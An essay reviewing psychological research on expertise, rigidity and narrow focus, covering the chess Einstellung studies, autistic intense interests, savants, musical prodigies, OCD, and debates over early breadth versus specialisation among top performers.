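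Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), tested whether the years of practice that make a chess expert have the same effect as a few minutes of practice. They showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the quickest way to win. Players could win in five moves with smothered mate, a famous sequence that most players learn as children, or in three with a less familiar sequence. In a second experiment, other players looked for the best move in four positions where a familiar move was good but another was better.

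| Players | Standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the three-move win | Found the best move in the four positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 35% |

The players who missed the three-move win all found it when Bilalić and colleagues moved one piece so that the familiar solution, smothered mate, no longer worked. They had the skill to find the shorter win, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it.

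To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave weaker players positions without the familiar answer. In the second experiment, players two standard deviations above average found 91% of the best moves, about the same as the grandmasters and international masters who were distracted by the familiar move. Masters, who were four standard deviations above average, did about as well with the distraction as players one standard deviation above average did without it (69% compared with 66%). The familiar move lowered these experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap that normally makes a game hopelessly one-sided.

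Twelve other strong players who saw both solutions to the first problem predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. One of the twelve had told the researchers that they would have to find a harder problem.

In the first experiment, all the players, including the grandmasters, first thought of the familiar idea, smothered mate, and then looked for something quicker. Those who succeeded did not search longer. The grandmasters typically needed about seven seconds to find the three-move win, while the candidate masters gave up after about eight. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the strongest players knew more patterns and could recall the rarer ones faster. In the second experiment, greater knowledge also helped some players see the best move before the familiar one came to mind.

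The perfect score for grandmasters comes from only six people. Using a statistical model fitted to all the ratings, Bilalić and colleagues estimated that an average grandmaster has a 64% chance of finding the three-move win, compared with 32% for an international master, 12% for a master and 1% for a candidate master. The chance clearly rises with skill, but even very strong players probably miss such moves fairly often.

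In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked chess players' eye movements and found that a player's first idea directed attention towards information that fitted it and away from information that did not. This happened even when the players believed they were looking for alternatives. Someone can therefore be sincerely willing to change method and still be unable to, and asking people how open-minded they are would not detect this.

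This kind of rigidity often does very little harm. A win in five moves counts as much as a win in three, and a player who accepts the first good answer saves time for harder decisions. Experts also tend to avoid a familiar move when it is an obvious blunder. The danger is greatest when the flaw is hard to see. In one of the four positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of the candidate masters found the best move, compared with 75% of the grandmasters and international masters.

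A third experiment tested whether players could return to a plan after rejecting it. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions. A standard plan worked in the first, failed in the second because a bishop stood on a different square, and worked again in the third even though the bishop had not moved back. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most players had considered and dismissed it. The best players were dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they rechecked whether the old objection still applied.

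### Does expertise make people rigid?

The chess results seem to contradict the common view, supported by several studies, that people become set in their ways as they gain expertise. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble than novices adjusting to the deeper changes. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles in which baseball terms suggested the wrong answer. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass.

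Bilalić and colleagues object that all these studies tested experts outside their own field. A bridge champion is not an expert in a game with new rules, and serving drinks does not involve estimating angles. The bridge experts also played the altered game better than the novices did. A later study of the tilted glasses, with better controls, found the opposite result, that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

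Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that experts can suffer from "cognitive entrenchment", in which their understanding of their field becomes very stable and hard to revise. But he argues that experts can avoid this when their work keeps changing, which makes them revise old assumptions, and when they pay attention to matters outside their field, which gives them other ideas to draw on.

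Chess has had the same rules for centuries, so what a player learned twenty years ago is still true. Extra knowledge can make a grandmaster more flexible because it supplies more alternatives. In a field where the rules change, an expert with the same knowledge might keep using methods that no longer work. The bridge study tested such a change, and experts lost part, but not all, of their advantage. Dane's argument is theoretical, though, and showing how much the environment matters would require studies of people in both stable and changing fields.

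The chess experiments also concern achievement more than intelligence. Bilalić and colleagues compared players by rating and did not give them IQ tests. Among ranked players, fluid reasoning correlates only weakly with chess skill, so the grandmasters' flexibility may depend mostly on what they know about chess. A grandmaster who quickly abandons a second-best move might be no better than anyone else at abandoning a failing business or deciding to spend less time on chess.

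## Narrow interests in autism, savant skill, prodigies and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Most people in the studies discussed so far had fairly ordinary focus. Autistic people with intense interests, savants, child prodigies and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) focus much more narrowly. If extreme focus usually accompanied high general intelligence, all four groups should tend to score well on IQ tests.

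| Group | Form of narrow focus | General intelligence | Does the person value the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people with intense interests | Long hours on one or several topics | Very varied, with a below-average mean | Usually |
| Savants | Outstanding skill in one area | Well below the level of the skill, by definition | Often |
| Musical prodigies | Heavy practice in childhood | Above average, but perhaps no higher than other musicians' | Usually |
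| People with OCD | Repeated unwanted thoughts or acts | Below that of healthy people in a recent clinical sample | Usually not |

The groups overlap, because some savants, prodigies and people with OCD are also autistic.

### Intense interests in autism

Autism involves repetitive behaviour, unusual responses to sounds, lights or textures, and difficulties with social communication. The American diagnostic manual also lists "highly restricted, fixated interests that are abnormal in intensity or focus". A child might be absorbed in animals or a video game, or in something few people notice, such as traffic lights.

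Around 75% to 95% of autistic people have narrow interests, according to Bayer and Dziobek (2026) in *Special Interests in Autism*. These interests occur at all levels of intellectual functioning, according to *Affective Responses by Adults with Autism Are Reduced to Social Images but Elevated to Images Related to Circumscribed Interests*, so having one is a poor guide to a person's intelligence.

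Autistic people's interests are intense. Bayer and Dziobek surveyed 60 autistic and 122 non-autistic adults and found that the autistic adults spent an average of 28.6 hours a week on their interests, compared with 14.2 hours for the others. Differences in employment did not explain the gap.

Exclusivity is less clear, because many autistic people have several interests at once. In one earlier study, parents listed an average of 11 to 15 interests per child. *Autistic interests* (Caldwell-Harris, 2026) analysed 260 posts from online forums, mostly ones for autistic women, and about 20% described a wide range of intellectual interests, such as marine biology and Victorian architecture. But most of the posts answered broad questions, such as what people's special interests were, which invite a list. People who write about their interests online also may not be typical.

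*A Nexus Model of Restricted Interests in Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes eye-tracking experiments in which autistic people's attention to their interests reduced their attention to social images. An autistic person could therefore have broad intellectual interests and still neglect friendship.

About 30% of the forum posts distinguished current interests from earlier ones, and 15% described how the poster's interests had changed over their life. *Typical versus delayed speech onset influences verbal reporting of autistic interests*, however, describes intense interests as persisting across development. Both can be true if a person always has some intense interest but the topic changes, for example from dinosaurs to trains to linguistics. That person has a lasting tendency to become absorbed in things but has not kept one goal.

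### Do the interests vary with IQ?

*Profiles of circumscribed interests in autistic youth* (Spackman, Smillie and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,892 autistic people aged 3 to 18. Parents rated their child's interest in 15 ordinary topics, such as science and fictional characters, and eight unusual ones, such as dates and the visual details of objects. The researchers then used a statistical method to group children with similar ratings.

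Most children (1,357) had relatively low ratings throughout. A second group of 416 had strong interests mainly in ordinary topics, and a third group of 106 stood out for their unusual interests. The second group had slightly higher IQs, averaging close to the 90–109 band, while the other two groups averaged close to the 80–89 band. Group membership accounted for only about 2% of the differences in IQ. Parents supplied the IQ scores, and only about half of the children had one.

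This is weak evidence that more intelligent children have more intense interests, and it does not show that their interests are more exclusive. The higher-IQ group's ratings on the 15 ordinary topics add up to about 25 points per child, compared with 12 in the low-interest group. A single topic can contribute no more than about five points, so a child who cared only about trains would have a low total. Children in the higher-IQ group typically had some interest in at least five topics.

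Spackman and colleagues suggest that some ordinary interests, such as science, may require a certain level of ability. Intelligence would then affect which topics a child can pursue rather than how narrowly the child pursues them. An earlier study also found that autistic people with higher IQs tended to have stronger ordinary interests. Their unusual interests were weaker. Other studies found no link or a negative link between IQ and intense interests, but they often left out people with intellectual disabilities or combined ordinary and unusual interests in one score.

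Rigidity shows a more consistent pattern. In *Genetic correlates of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism*, Warrier, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed parents' questionnaire answers about 24,420 autistic people. One of the traits they identified was insistence on sameness, which includes distress at changes in routine. Autistic people with higher IQs tended to have less of it. But they also scored lower on the five other traits, including social difficulties, so the result may reflect milder difficulties overall rather than anything specific to rigidity.

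### Interests and well-being

*Special interests and subjective wellbeing in autistic adults* (2018) found no difference in well-being between autistic adults with and without special interests. Among those with a special interest, people who were more motivated to pursue it reported higher well-being, but people whose interest was very intense reported lower well-being.

The causes could run in either direction. Very long hours might crowd out sleep and friends, or unhappy people might spend more time on their interests to cope. The survey by Bayer and Dziobek gives some support to the second explanation. Autistic adults were more likely than other adults to turn to an interest when sad, anxious or exhausted, and less likely to turn to other people. When things were going well, the two groups did not differ significantly in their likelihood of turning to an interest.

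Autistic adults also reported many more negative consequences of their interests, such as conflict and stigma. Some of this harm comes from other people's reactions rather than from the interest itself. Other participants described pressure, frustration and difficulty stopping, which sounds more like obsessive passion. Bayer and Dziobek point out the similarity, but they did not measure harmonious and obsessive passion separately.

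### Autism genetics and intelligence

Many common genetic variants each make autism slightly more likely, and almost everyone carries some of them. Researchers can add up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score, then test whether that score correlates with intelligence among people who are not autistic.

Clarke, Lupton and colleagues (2015), in *Common polygenic risk for autism spectrum disorder*, calculated polygenic scores for autism for 9,863 Scottish adults who had taken tests of vocabulary, memory, verbal fluency and mental speed. People with higher polygenic scores did slightly better on the tests, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. Each standard deviation increase in polygenic score was associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in general ability, or about one IQ point. The figure was the same in a sample of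 921 young Australians, but there was no clear link among 1,522 older people in two other Scottish groups.

*Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* lists four early studies, including this one, that found a positive link. All four used the same genetic data from autistic people to identify the variants, so they are not fully independent. An effect of about one IQ point also hardly justifies the paper's title.

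Later work with more data has also found a small positive genetic link between autism and cognitive ability. *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* reports two partly separate sets of common genetic variants, one more closely related to early diagnosis and the other to late diagnosis. The early-diagnosis set has a genetic correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 with cognitive ability. A genetic correlation measures how far the same variants influence two traits.

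Autistic people nevertheless have lower IQs on average. *Copy-number variants and polygenic risk for intelligence* (Schmilovich, Bourque and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,426 autistic people with 169,804 people from the general population. The autistic group's average was 0.69 standard deviations lower (about 10 IQ points), and its scores were about twice as spread out.

A wider spread of scores puts more people at both ends. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, about 23% of the autistic group would have an IQ below 70, compared with 1% of the general population, and about 9% would have one above 130, compared with 2%. These estimates are rough. Most of the autistic group's scores came from parents, and many autistic people in the genetic data had no score. Standard tests may also underestimate people who have trouble communicating.

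Rare variants help to explain why autistic people have a lower average IQ even though autism is linked to variants that raise intelligence. Schmilovich and colleagues examined deletions and duplications of stretches of DNA. Those affecting genes that people can rarely lose without harm made autism more likely and lowered cognitive ability. Common variants linked to higher intelligence also made autism slightly more likely.

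An invented example shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose that common variants add 2 points to the average IQ of autistic people, and that one in five also carries a rare variant that lowers IQ by 40 points. The four fifths without a rare variant average 102, and the rest average 62. The whole group averages 94, and its standard deviation rises from 15 to about 22. The common variants still raise everyone's IQ a little, but the rare variants lower the group's average by 8 points.

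Warrier and colleagues found a similar pattern among autistic people. IQ was lower in those with more high-impact new mutations, which neither parent carried, and higher in those with more of the common variants linked to intelligence. The two effects seemed to be additive.

The polygenic scores are for autism as a whole, including its social features, so they do not show that narrow interests go with intelligence. The closest genetic evidence on the individual features, from Warrier and colleagues, suggests the opposite, if anything. In their data, autistic people with more of the common variants linked to staying in education had fewer of autism's core features.

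### Savant skill

Savants have a talent far above their general level of ability. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* defines savants as people with a developmental condition, such as autism, and a remarkable talent in at least one area. In rare cases, the skill would be exceptional in anyone. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic, can draw highly detailed cityscapes from memory.

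*Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism* estimates that about half of savants are autistic, and that 10% to 30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities. The range is wider in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, which cites a popular estimate that 1 in 200 autistic people have savant abilities and a more recent estimate of about 1 in 3.

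Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* that much of the disagreement comes from definitions. A researcher who counts strengths relative to a person's other abilities would include a boy with an IQ of 60 who draws as well as most children his age, but one who looks for skills that are rare in the general population would not.

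The range of IQ among savants also depends on the definition. Some researchers use the term only for people with cognitive impairments, which rules out most people with high IQs. A definition that requires only a developmental condition and a large gap between talent and general ability could include an autistic person with an IQ of 110 and an extraordinary memory for music.

Savant skills cluster in a few areas. The *Nexus Model* paper cites a 1978 survey by the psychologist Bernard Rimland, in which 53% of savants had skills in music, 40% in memorisation, 25% in mathematics or calculation and 19% in art. Nearly all had a prodigious memory.

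Researchers have proposed several explanations for these skills:

- **Practice.** A person who returns to the same topic every day gets a great deal of practice at it. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do with them?* describes evidence that intense interests help autistic people learn and may contribute to special abilities.
- **Attention to detail.** Many autistic people tend to notice parts before wholes. This could help with drawing a building window by window or picking out a single note in a chord. In one study, parents of children with special abilities described more of this kind of attention, though the researchers relied entirely on the parents' reports.
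- **Brain development.** Areas that usually specialise in faces and other social information might instead come to specialise in the person's favourite subject.

These explanations are compatible. For example, someone who notices fine detail may enjoy drawing more and so practise more. None of the explanations predicts that the most strongly autistic people will be the most talented, and the evidence does not suggest this either. In the general population, children with special abilities have more autistic traits than other children, but among autistic people, those with special abilities tend to have fewer autistic traits or better social skills.

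Savants show that a person can have great skill in a narrow area without high general intelligence. Some can name the weekday for any date, a skill called calendar calculation. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so Christmas Day falls one weekday later each year, or two if a leap day comes in between. It falls on a Friday in 2026, a Saturday in 2027 and a Monday in 2028. Someone who learns enough of these patterns can answer almost instantly without knowing much about anything else. Few problems are so self-contained. Running a hospital, for example, requires knowledge of medicine, money and people, and the rules keep changing.

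Many autistic people have intense interests but no exceptional skill, so savants do not prove that narrow focus produces talent. They also cannot show how talent and intelligence are related in general, because savants are by definition people whose talent is out of line with their other abilities. For example, a brilliant pianist with an IQ of 140 and no developmental condition does not count as a savant.

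### Prodigies and the "rage to master"

Child prodigies reach an exceptionally high level in a field before adolescence. The psychologist Ellen Winner used "rage to master" for the drive that keeps them interested and lets them practise for long periods. Other researchers have noted that the phrase covers several things, including flow, obsessive passion and enjoyment of the activity for its own sake.

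Joanne Ruthsatz and colleagues tested 18 prodigies in fields including music, art and mathematics. The eight musicians had an average IQ of 129, higher than about 97% of the population, and did especially well on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. But the study had no comparison group, so other serious young musicians might have scored as highly. The average is also uncertain because it comes from only eight people. If their IQs varied as much as those of the general population, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 116 to 142.

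Marion-St-Onge, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes Musical Prodigies?*, added the missing comparison by studying 19 current or former prodigies, aged 12 to 34, alongside 35 other musicians and 16 people with little musical training. They recruited the prodigies through online searches, public announcements and recommendations from musicians and teachers. Before the age of 14, each prodigy had to have won major or repeated competitions, played with an orchestra, or appeared on television or in a documentary for their talent.

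The average IQ in each group was between 113 and 120, with no significant differences. The prodigies also did not have better working memory, more autistic traits or a distinctive personality. Nearly all the adults in the study had been to university, which may explain why every group was above average. The small samples could have hidden a moderate difference, since the margin of error for the IQ gap between the prodigies and the other musicians is about 9 points either way.

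On average, the prodigies did practise more intensively. By the age of 14, they had practised for an average of 4,563 hours, or about ten hours a week since they started, compared with 2,027 hours, or about five a week, for musicians who had started at a similar age. But around half of the prodigies had practised no more than the other early starters, so unusual practice cannot explain every prodigy. An earlier study estimated from the difficulty of the pieces prodigies played that they learned about twice as fast as their peers, so some may practise more because they improve so quickly.

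The results only partly support the idea of a rage to master. Prodigies reported more flow during practice than other early starters, though not clearly more than musicians who had started later. They also described their initial motivation to play as more external than late starters described theirs, and four called it completely external. Parents may have pushed them to start, and their own enthusiasm may have come later. Most of the prodigies were adults recalling their childhood, so their memories may be unreliable.

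Marion-St-Onge and colleagues did not ask what the prodigies had given up for music. Ten hours a week is a lot for a child, but it leaves time for other pursuits.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with OCD have intrusive thoughts, which often cause anxiety, and feel driven to repeat certain acts. A man might wash his hands forty times a day although he knows they are clean. He would score high on intensity and rigidity because he spends so much time on one activity and continues despite the evidence. But he probably does not value washing his hands and would much rather do something else.

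One way to tell compulsion from devotion is to imagine a pill that removes the urge without side effects. The man would probably take it, which would show that the compulsion works against his goals. A mathematician who loves her work would probably refuse a pill that made her indifferent to mathematics, because she wants to prove theorems and would stop if she took it. Her refusal fits Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals.

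Recent clinical data do not support the idea that OCD goes with high intelligence, which some people believe, perhaps because its careful routines look like conscientiousness. In *Characterizing executive dysfunctions in patients with schizo-obsessive comorbidity*, patients with OCD had lower estimated IQs than healthy people. Clinic patients may have more severe problems than other people with OCD, and anxiety or slow, repeated checking could lower test scores without affecting the ability to reason.

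More evidence is available on flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks. *Executive Functioning and Clinical Variables in Patients with Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reviews meta-analyses that found medium-sized deficits in people with OCD. A medium difference is conventionally half a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen person without OCD would do better than a randomly chosen person with it about 64% of the time. Many of the original studies did not properly account for anxiety and depression, which could explain part of the difference.

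Highly intelligent people do not seem to be especially prone to mental disorders in general. In *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to compare 16,137 people whose general intelligence was at least two standard deviations above average with people closer to the average. They argue that studies with the opposite result often had biased samples, poor comparison groups or too few participants. Their conclusion is about mental disorders broadly, so it is only indirect evidence on OCD.

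Intense interests and compulsions are not always easy to tell apart. *Prevalence and Correlates of the Concurrence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Obsessive Compulsive Disorder in Children and Adolescents* cites a Finnish study of 3,372 young people with OCD, in which 13.4% of the males and 3.4% of the females were also autistic. An autistic teenager who sorts a coin collection every evening might love doing it, or might feel unable to sleep until every coin is in place. Both would get the same score on a questionnaire that asked only about hours and routines.

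## Breadth and focus in the careers of top performers

For a century, psychologists have studied what separates people who reach the top of a field from other able people. Early researchers credited persistence, and later ones added long working hours. Much of the recent evidence seems to favour breadth, though critics argue that selection effects produced part of that evidence.

### Persistence in geniuses and gifted children

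In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published a study of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850, including Newton, Mozart and Goethe. She estimated their childhood IQs from biographers' accounts of what they had done at each age. Her estimate for John Stuart Mill, who began learning Greek at three, was 190. Cox also had 100 of the group rated on 67 character traits. She concluded that people with the greatest persistence and high, but not the highest, intelligence become more eminent than the most intelligent people with somewhat less persistence.

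The raters knew how each life had turned out, which may have affected how persistent they thought each person was. The IQ estimates also depended on how much biographers had written down. Copernicus's estimate was only 105, largely because little is known about his childhood. Estimated IQ correlated with eminence at about 0.25, but the correlation fell to about 0.16 when Cox allowed for the quality of the records.

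Cox's geniuses were persistent, but they seem to have had broad interests. Ralph White studied the same people in 1931 and concluded that the typical genius had a wider range of interests than the typical college graduate.

Lewis Terman, who supervised Cox, started with children rather than eminent adults. In the 1920s he selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, and his team followed them for the rest of their lives. In 1940 the team compared the 150 men who had made the most of their ability, judged mainly by their careers, with the 150 who had made the least of it. The two groups' childhood IQs differed by only a few points. The men, their wives and their parents rated the successful group much higher on self-confidence, freedom from feelings of inferiority, persistence, and "integration toward goals", meaning working towards something rather than drifting.

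A man with a career, a family and a garden could score high on integration toward goals, so a high score does not necessarily mean goal fixation. Success may have made the men more confident, and the successful group tended to come from better-educated families. Terman had chosen everyone for a high IQ, so the small IQ gap between the groups does not show that persistence matters more than intelligence in the general population.

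### Long hours and the rest of life

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth also chose its participants long before they had careers, using SAT scores to identify able children. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning about four decades earlier. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they had published 85 books and more than 7,500 academic articles. A random group of 1,650 people would achieve far less, but more than 90% of the participants held none of these posts.

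People in the project differed greatly in how much they wanted to work. In their thirties, some did not want to work more than 40 hours a week even in their ideal job, while others were willing to work more than 60. Someone who works 65 hours a week puts in as much time in 20 years as someone who works 45 hours does in 29.

The project also surveyed 714 graduate students in leading American science and engineering departments in 1992. Kira McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) compared those who had become leaders 25 years later, such as full professors at research universities and chief executives, with those who had not. The leaders preferred longer hours and worked them, and the researchers describe them as "more exclusively career-focused". Leading jobs require long hours, so success may explain some of this difference. But the groups already differed in interests, values and personality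 early in graduate school.

These results support a link between intensity and achievement among people who are all very able. They are less informative about whether high achievers neglect everything else, because a 60-hour week still leaves about 50 waking hours for other things. If the most successful people had neglected everything else, their health and families would probably have suffered. Kell, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow looked for such harm in 2022, using data on 1,826 gifted people and 496 of the former graduate students. In midlife, people with exceptional careers were about as healthy, as satisfied with life and as close to their families as people with more ordinary careers, or slightly better off. Participants reported on their own lives, and those whose lives had gone badly may have been less likely to answer. Still, the results make it unlikely that great success usually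 requires sacrificing everything else.

### The hobbies of Nobel laureates

In 2008 the physiologist and historian of science Robert Root-Bernstein and his colleagues counted the arts and crafts hobbies mentioned in biographies and obituaries of 510 Nobel laureates in the sciences and 2,900 members of the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society. They compared the counts with results from a 1936 survey of members of Sigma Xi, a large scientific society, and a 1982 survey of the American public.

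*Top scientists are more artistic* (2015), a Marginal Revolution blog post, summarises results showing that the average scientist was no more likely than a member of the public to have an artistic or craft hobby. Compared with the average scientist, members of the National Academy were 1.7 times as likely to have one, members of the Royal Society 1.9 times and Nobel laureates 2.85 times.

Root-Bernstein advises caution in comparing data collected in different ways and at different times, according to Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics. The figure of 2.85 comes from comparing biographies with a 1936 questionnaire. Comparing laureates with academy members is fairer, because the information on both comes from accounts of their lives. Laureates were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely as academy members to have a hobby.

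Even this gap could come from differences in the length of the biographies. Suppose laureates and academy members were equally likely to paint or play an instrument, but writers mentioned it for 80% of the laureates who did and 50% of the academy members who did. Laureates would then appear 1.6 times as likely as academy members to have such a hobby. Family background could also contribute to the gap, because wealthy parents can pay for both music lessons and a good scientific education.

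The hobbies are therefore weak evidence that breadth helps scientists succeed, but better evidence that scientists can win a Nobel Prize without giving up everything else, because many laureates did.

Some hobbies may also help with scientific work. *Top Scientific Work Correlated with Serious Arts and Crafts Engagement* (2013), from a2ru, an alliance of universities that promotes the arts, describes an earlier study by Root-Bernstein, Maurine Bernstein and Helen Garnier. In that study, the most successful scientists had outside activities closely connected with their research, while less successful colleagues had fewer outside activities and did not connect them with their research. For example, a chemist who sculpts might become better at picturing molecules. People with harmonious passion tend to prefer activities like this, which serve several goals at once.

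### A review of 34,839 top performers

The widest-ranging case for early breadth is a review by Güllich and colleagues in *Science* (December 2025). It combines 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who reached international level, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and composers of famous operas. It compares them with the young people and less successful adults in 66 earlier studies.

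The review reports three main findings:

1. Top young performers and top adult performers are mostly different people. In sport, chess and education, the two groups are nearly 90% different.
2. The very best adults had typically done worse when young than the adults who later ranked just below them.
3. The very best adults had spent more time on other disciplines in their early years and, where researchers had measured it, less time on their own.

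The sports data are the most detailed. World-class athletes, meaning adults who had won international medals or finished in the top ten, started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less. They had also practised other sports more, typically two over nine years of childhood and adolescence. The best junior athletes, by contrast, had started early and concentrated on one sport.

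The table gives the size of the differences in standard deviations.

| Field | Who the very best were compared with | More practice in other disciplines | Slower early progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | National-class athletes | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Science | Other leading scientists | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Opera | The same composers' and their rivals' less successful operas | 0.39 | No data |
| Chess | Players ranked 4th to 10th | No data | 0.56 |

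These differences are medium-sized, so the groups overlap a great deal. The typical champion was less specialised than the typical runner-up but still serious about their discipline. Güllich and colleagues add that many world-class performers practised their own discipline a lot when young and were better at it than most of their peers.

The evidence outside sport is more limited. The science result draws partly on Root-Bernstein's count of hobbies, so it has the same weaknesses. It also draws on a comparison of 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had worked and studied more widely, were less likely to have received a scholarship as students, and took longer to become full professors.

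A study of 911 operas by 59 composers found that an opera tended to be less successful if its composer had already written many operas of the same type, and more successful if the composer had written more works of all kinds. But these composers all spent much of their lives writing music, so "breadth" here means something like writing both comic and tragic operas.

The chess result comes from only 24 players. Those who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at 14 than those who peaked between 4th and 10th. A player with a 62-point advantage would be expected to score about 59% of the points in a match. All the players were exceptional teenagers by any ordinary standard. The review lists the former world champion Viswanathan Anand among people who seemed less remarkable when young. But a reader commenting at The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, points out that he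 was playing for India's senior team at 15 and was national champion at 16.

### Three possible explanations

Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why early breadth might help:

- **Search and match.** People who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.
- **Enhanced learning capital.** Varied experience teaches people how to learn, which helps them keep improving later.
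- **Limited risks.** People who do not specialise too early are less likely to burn out, injure themselves or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

A simple model shows how search and match could work. Suppose a girl has ten years to become as good as possible at some sport. Her talent across sports follows a bell curve, and she has to play a sport for a year to learn how talented she is at it. After trying some sports, she spends her remaining years on her best one. Each year of practice in it, including the trial year, improves her performance by 0.2 standard deviations.

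| Sports tried | Average talent for the best one | Years of practice in it | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 2.36 |

She does best by trying three sports, which means giving up two years of practice in the one she chooses. But if a year of practice were worth more than 0.56 standard deviations, she would do better to choose a sport at random and never try another. The best amount of exploration therefore depends on how much practice matters compared with talent, which probably varies between fields.

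The benefit of specialising early seems to vary between sports. *The Association Between Early Sport Specialization and Injury and Career Outcomes* cites studies in which elite marathon runners and footballers who had specialised earlier performed better, and notes that many people consider early specialisation necessary in women's gymnastics and figure skating. The psychologist Edson Filho, quoted in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, points out that gymnasts peak much younger than other athletes. However, Güllich and colleagues report the same pattern in all types of Olympic sport. *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health* concludes that research has not shown a general advantage from specialising early, but has not proved that playing several sports is better for everyone.

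### What "90% different" means

Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% went on to do so as adults, and 28% of those who competed internationally as adults had also done so as juniors. Both figures are well above the 10% that readers could easily infer from the finding that early and adult stars are nearly 90% different.

Güllich and colleagues calculate their figure by dividing the number of people who were in both groups by the number who were in at least one. For example, if 18 of 100 international juniors compete internationally again as adults, and those 18 make up 28% of the adult group, that group has about 64 members. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 people, of whom 18, or about 12%, were in both.

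This measure can make groups look very different simply because one is larger than the other. For example, the review reports that the top 1% of children on tests of cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But even if all of those children became top earners, they would make up only a fifth of the top earners, and the groups would still be 80% different.

The computer scientist Alex Dimakis says the review commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common each group is to begin with. A hypothetical population of 10,000 young athletes, with numbers matched to the review's figures, shows the problem.

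| | Number | Later compete internationally as adults | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 95 | 17 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 9,905 | 44 | 0.4% |

A junior star was about 40 times as likely as anyone else to become an adult star. Most of the 61 adult stars nevertheless came from the others, who were a hundred times more numerous. In a famous example from Terman's study, none of the gifted children he selected won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, did.

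Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this. They put junior stars' advantage at 49 times, a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, and explain that it doesn't conflict with their findings. So the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The review recommends against choosing children for elite training by early performance, because this would leave out most future champions. But a coach with only 95 places would find far more future champions by choosing the junior stars than at random.

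### Did selection produce the pattern?

Dimakis's other objection is Berkson's paradox, in which selecting people by a combination of two traits creates a spurious negative correlation between them. Michel Nivard, whom Punditokraterne quotes, bases his objection on the same paradox.

Whether the objection holds depends on how people entered the samples. Güllich and colleagues mostly compare two groups defined by adult performance, such as world-class and national-class athletes. As with range restriction, choosing people by adult performance alone can weaken a positive link with early performance but cannot reverse it. One critic at The Common Reader agrees that starting with successful adults and looking back at their childhoods would avoid the paradox. Nivard's argument holds only if early performance also affected who entered the sample.

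This could easily happen in real careers, because people have to pass a filter to advance. A young footballer needs a place at an academy, and a young scientist needs a research post. Suppose that talent and early practice are unrelated, and that both count equally towards passing a filter that only 1% get through. Suppose also that a unit of early practice adds only 0.3 times as much to peak performance as a unit of talent, because everyone who got through has trained hard since. Early practice then correlates with peak performance at +0.29 in the whole population, but at −0.68 among those who passed the filter. Early practice helps everyone in this example, but the best performers among those who passed tended to have done less of it, because people who got through without much practice had to be unusually talented.

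The example is exaggerated, since luck and money also help people through filters. But it shows how a sample of adults can produce a reversal even when researchers choose it without considering early performance. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* finds that such reversals depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite".

Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, restriction of range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They rejected both because neither would explain why the links reverse at the highest level. That is a reasonable argument against those two, but Berkson's paradox can reverse a link. Güllich and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to critics who raised it.

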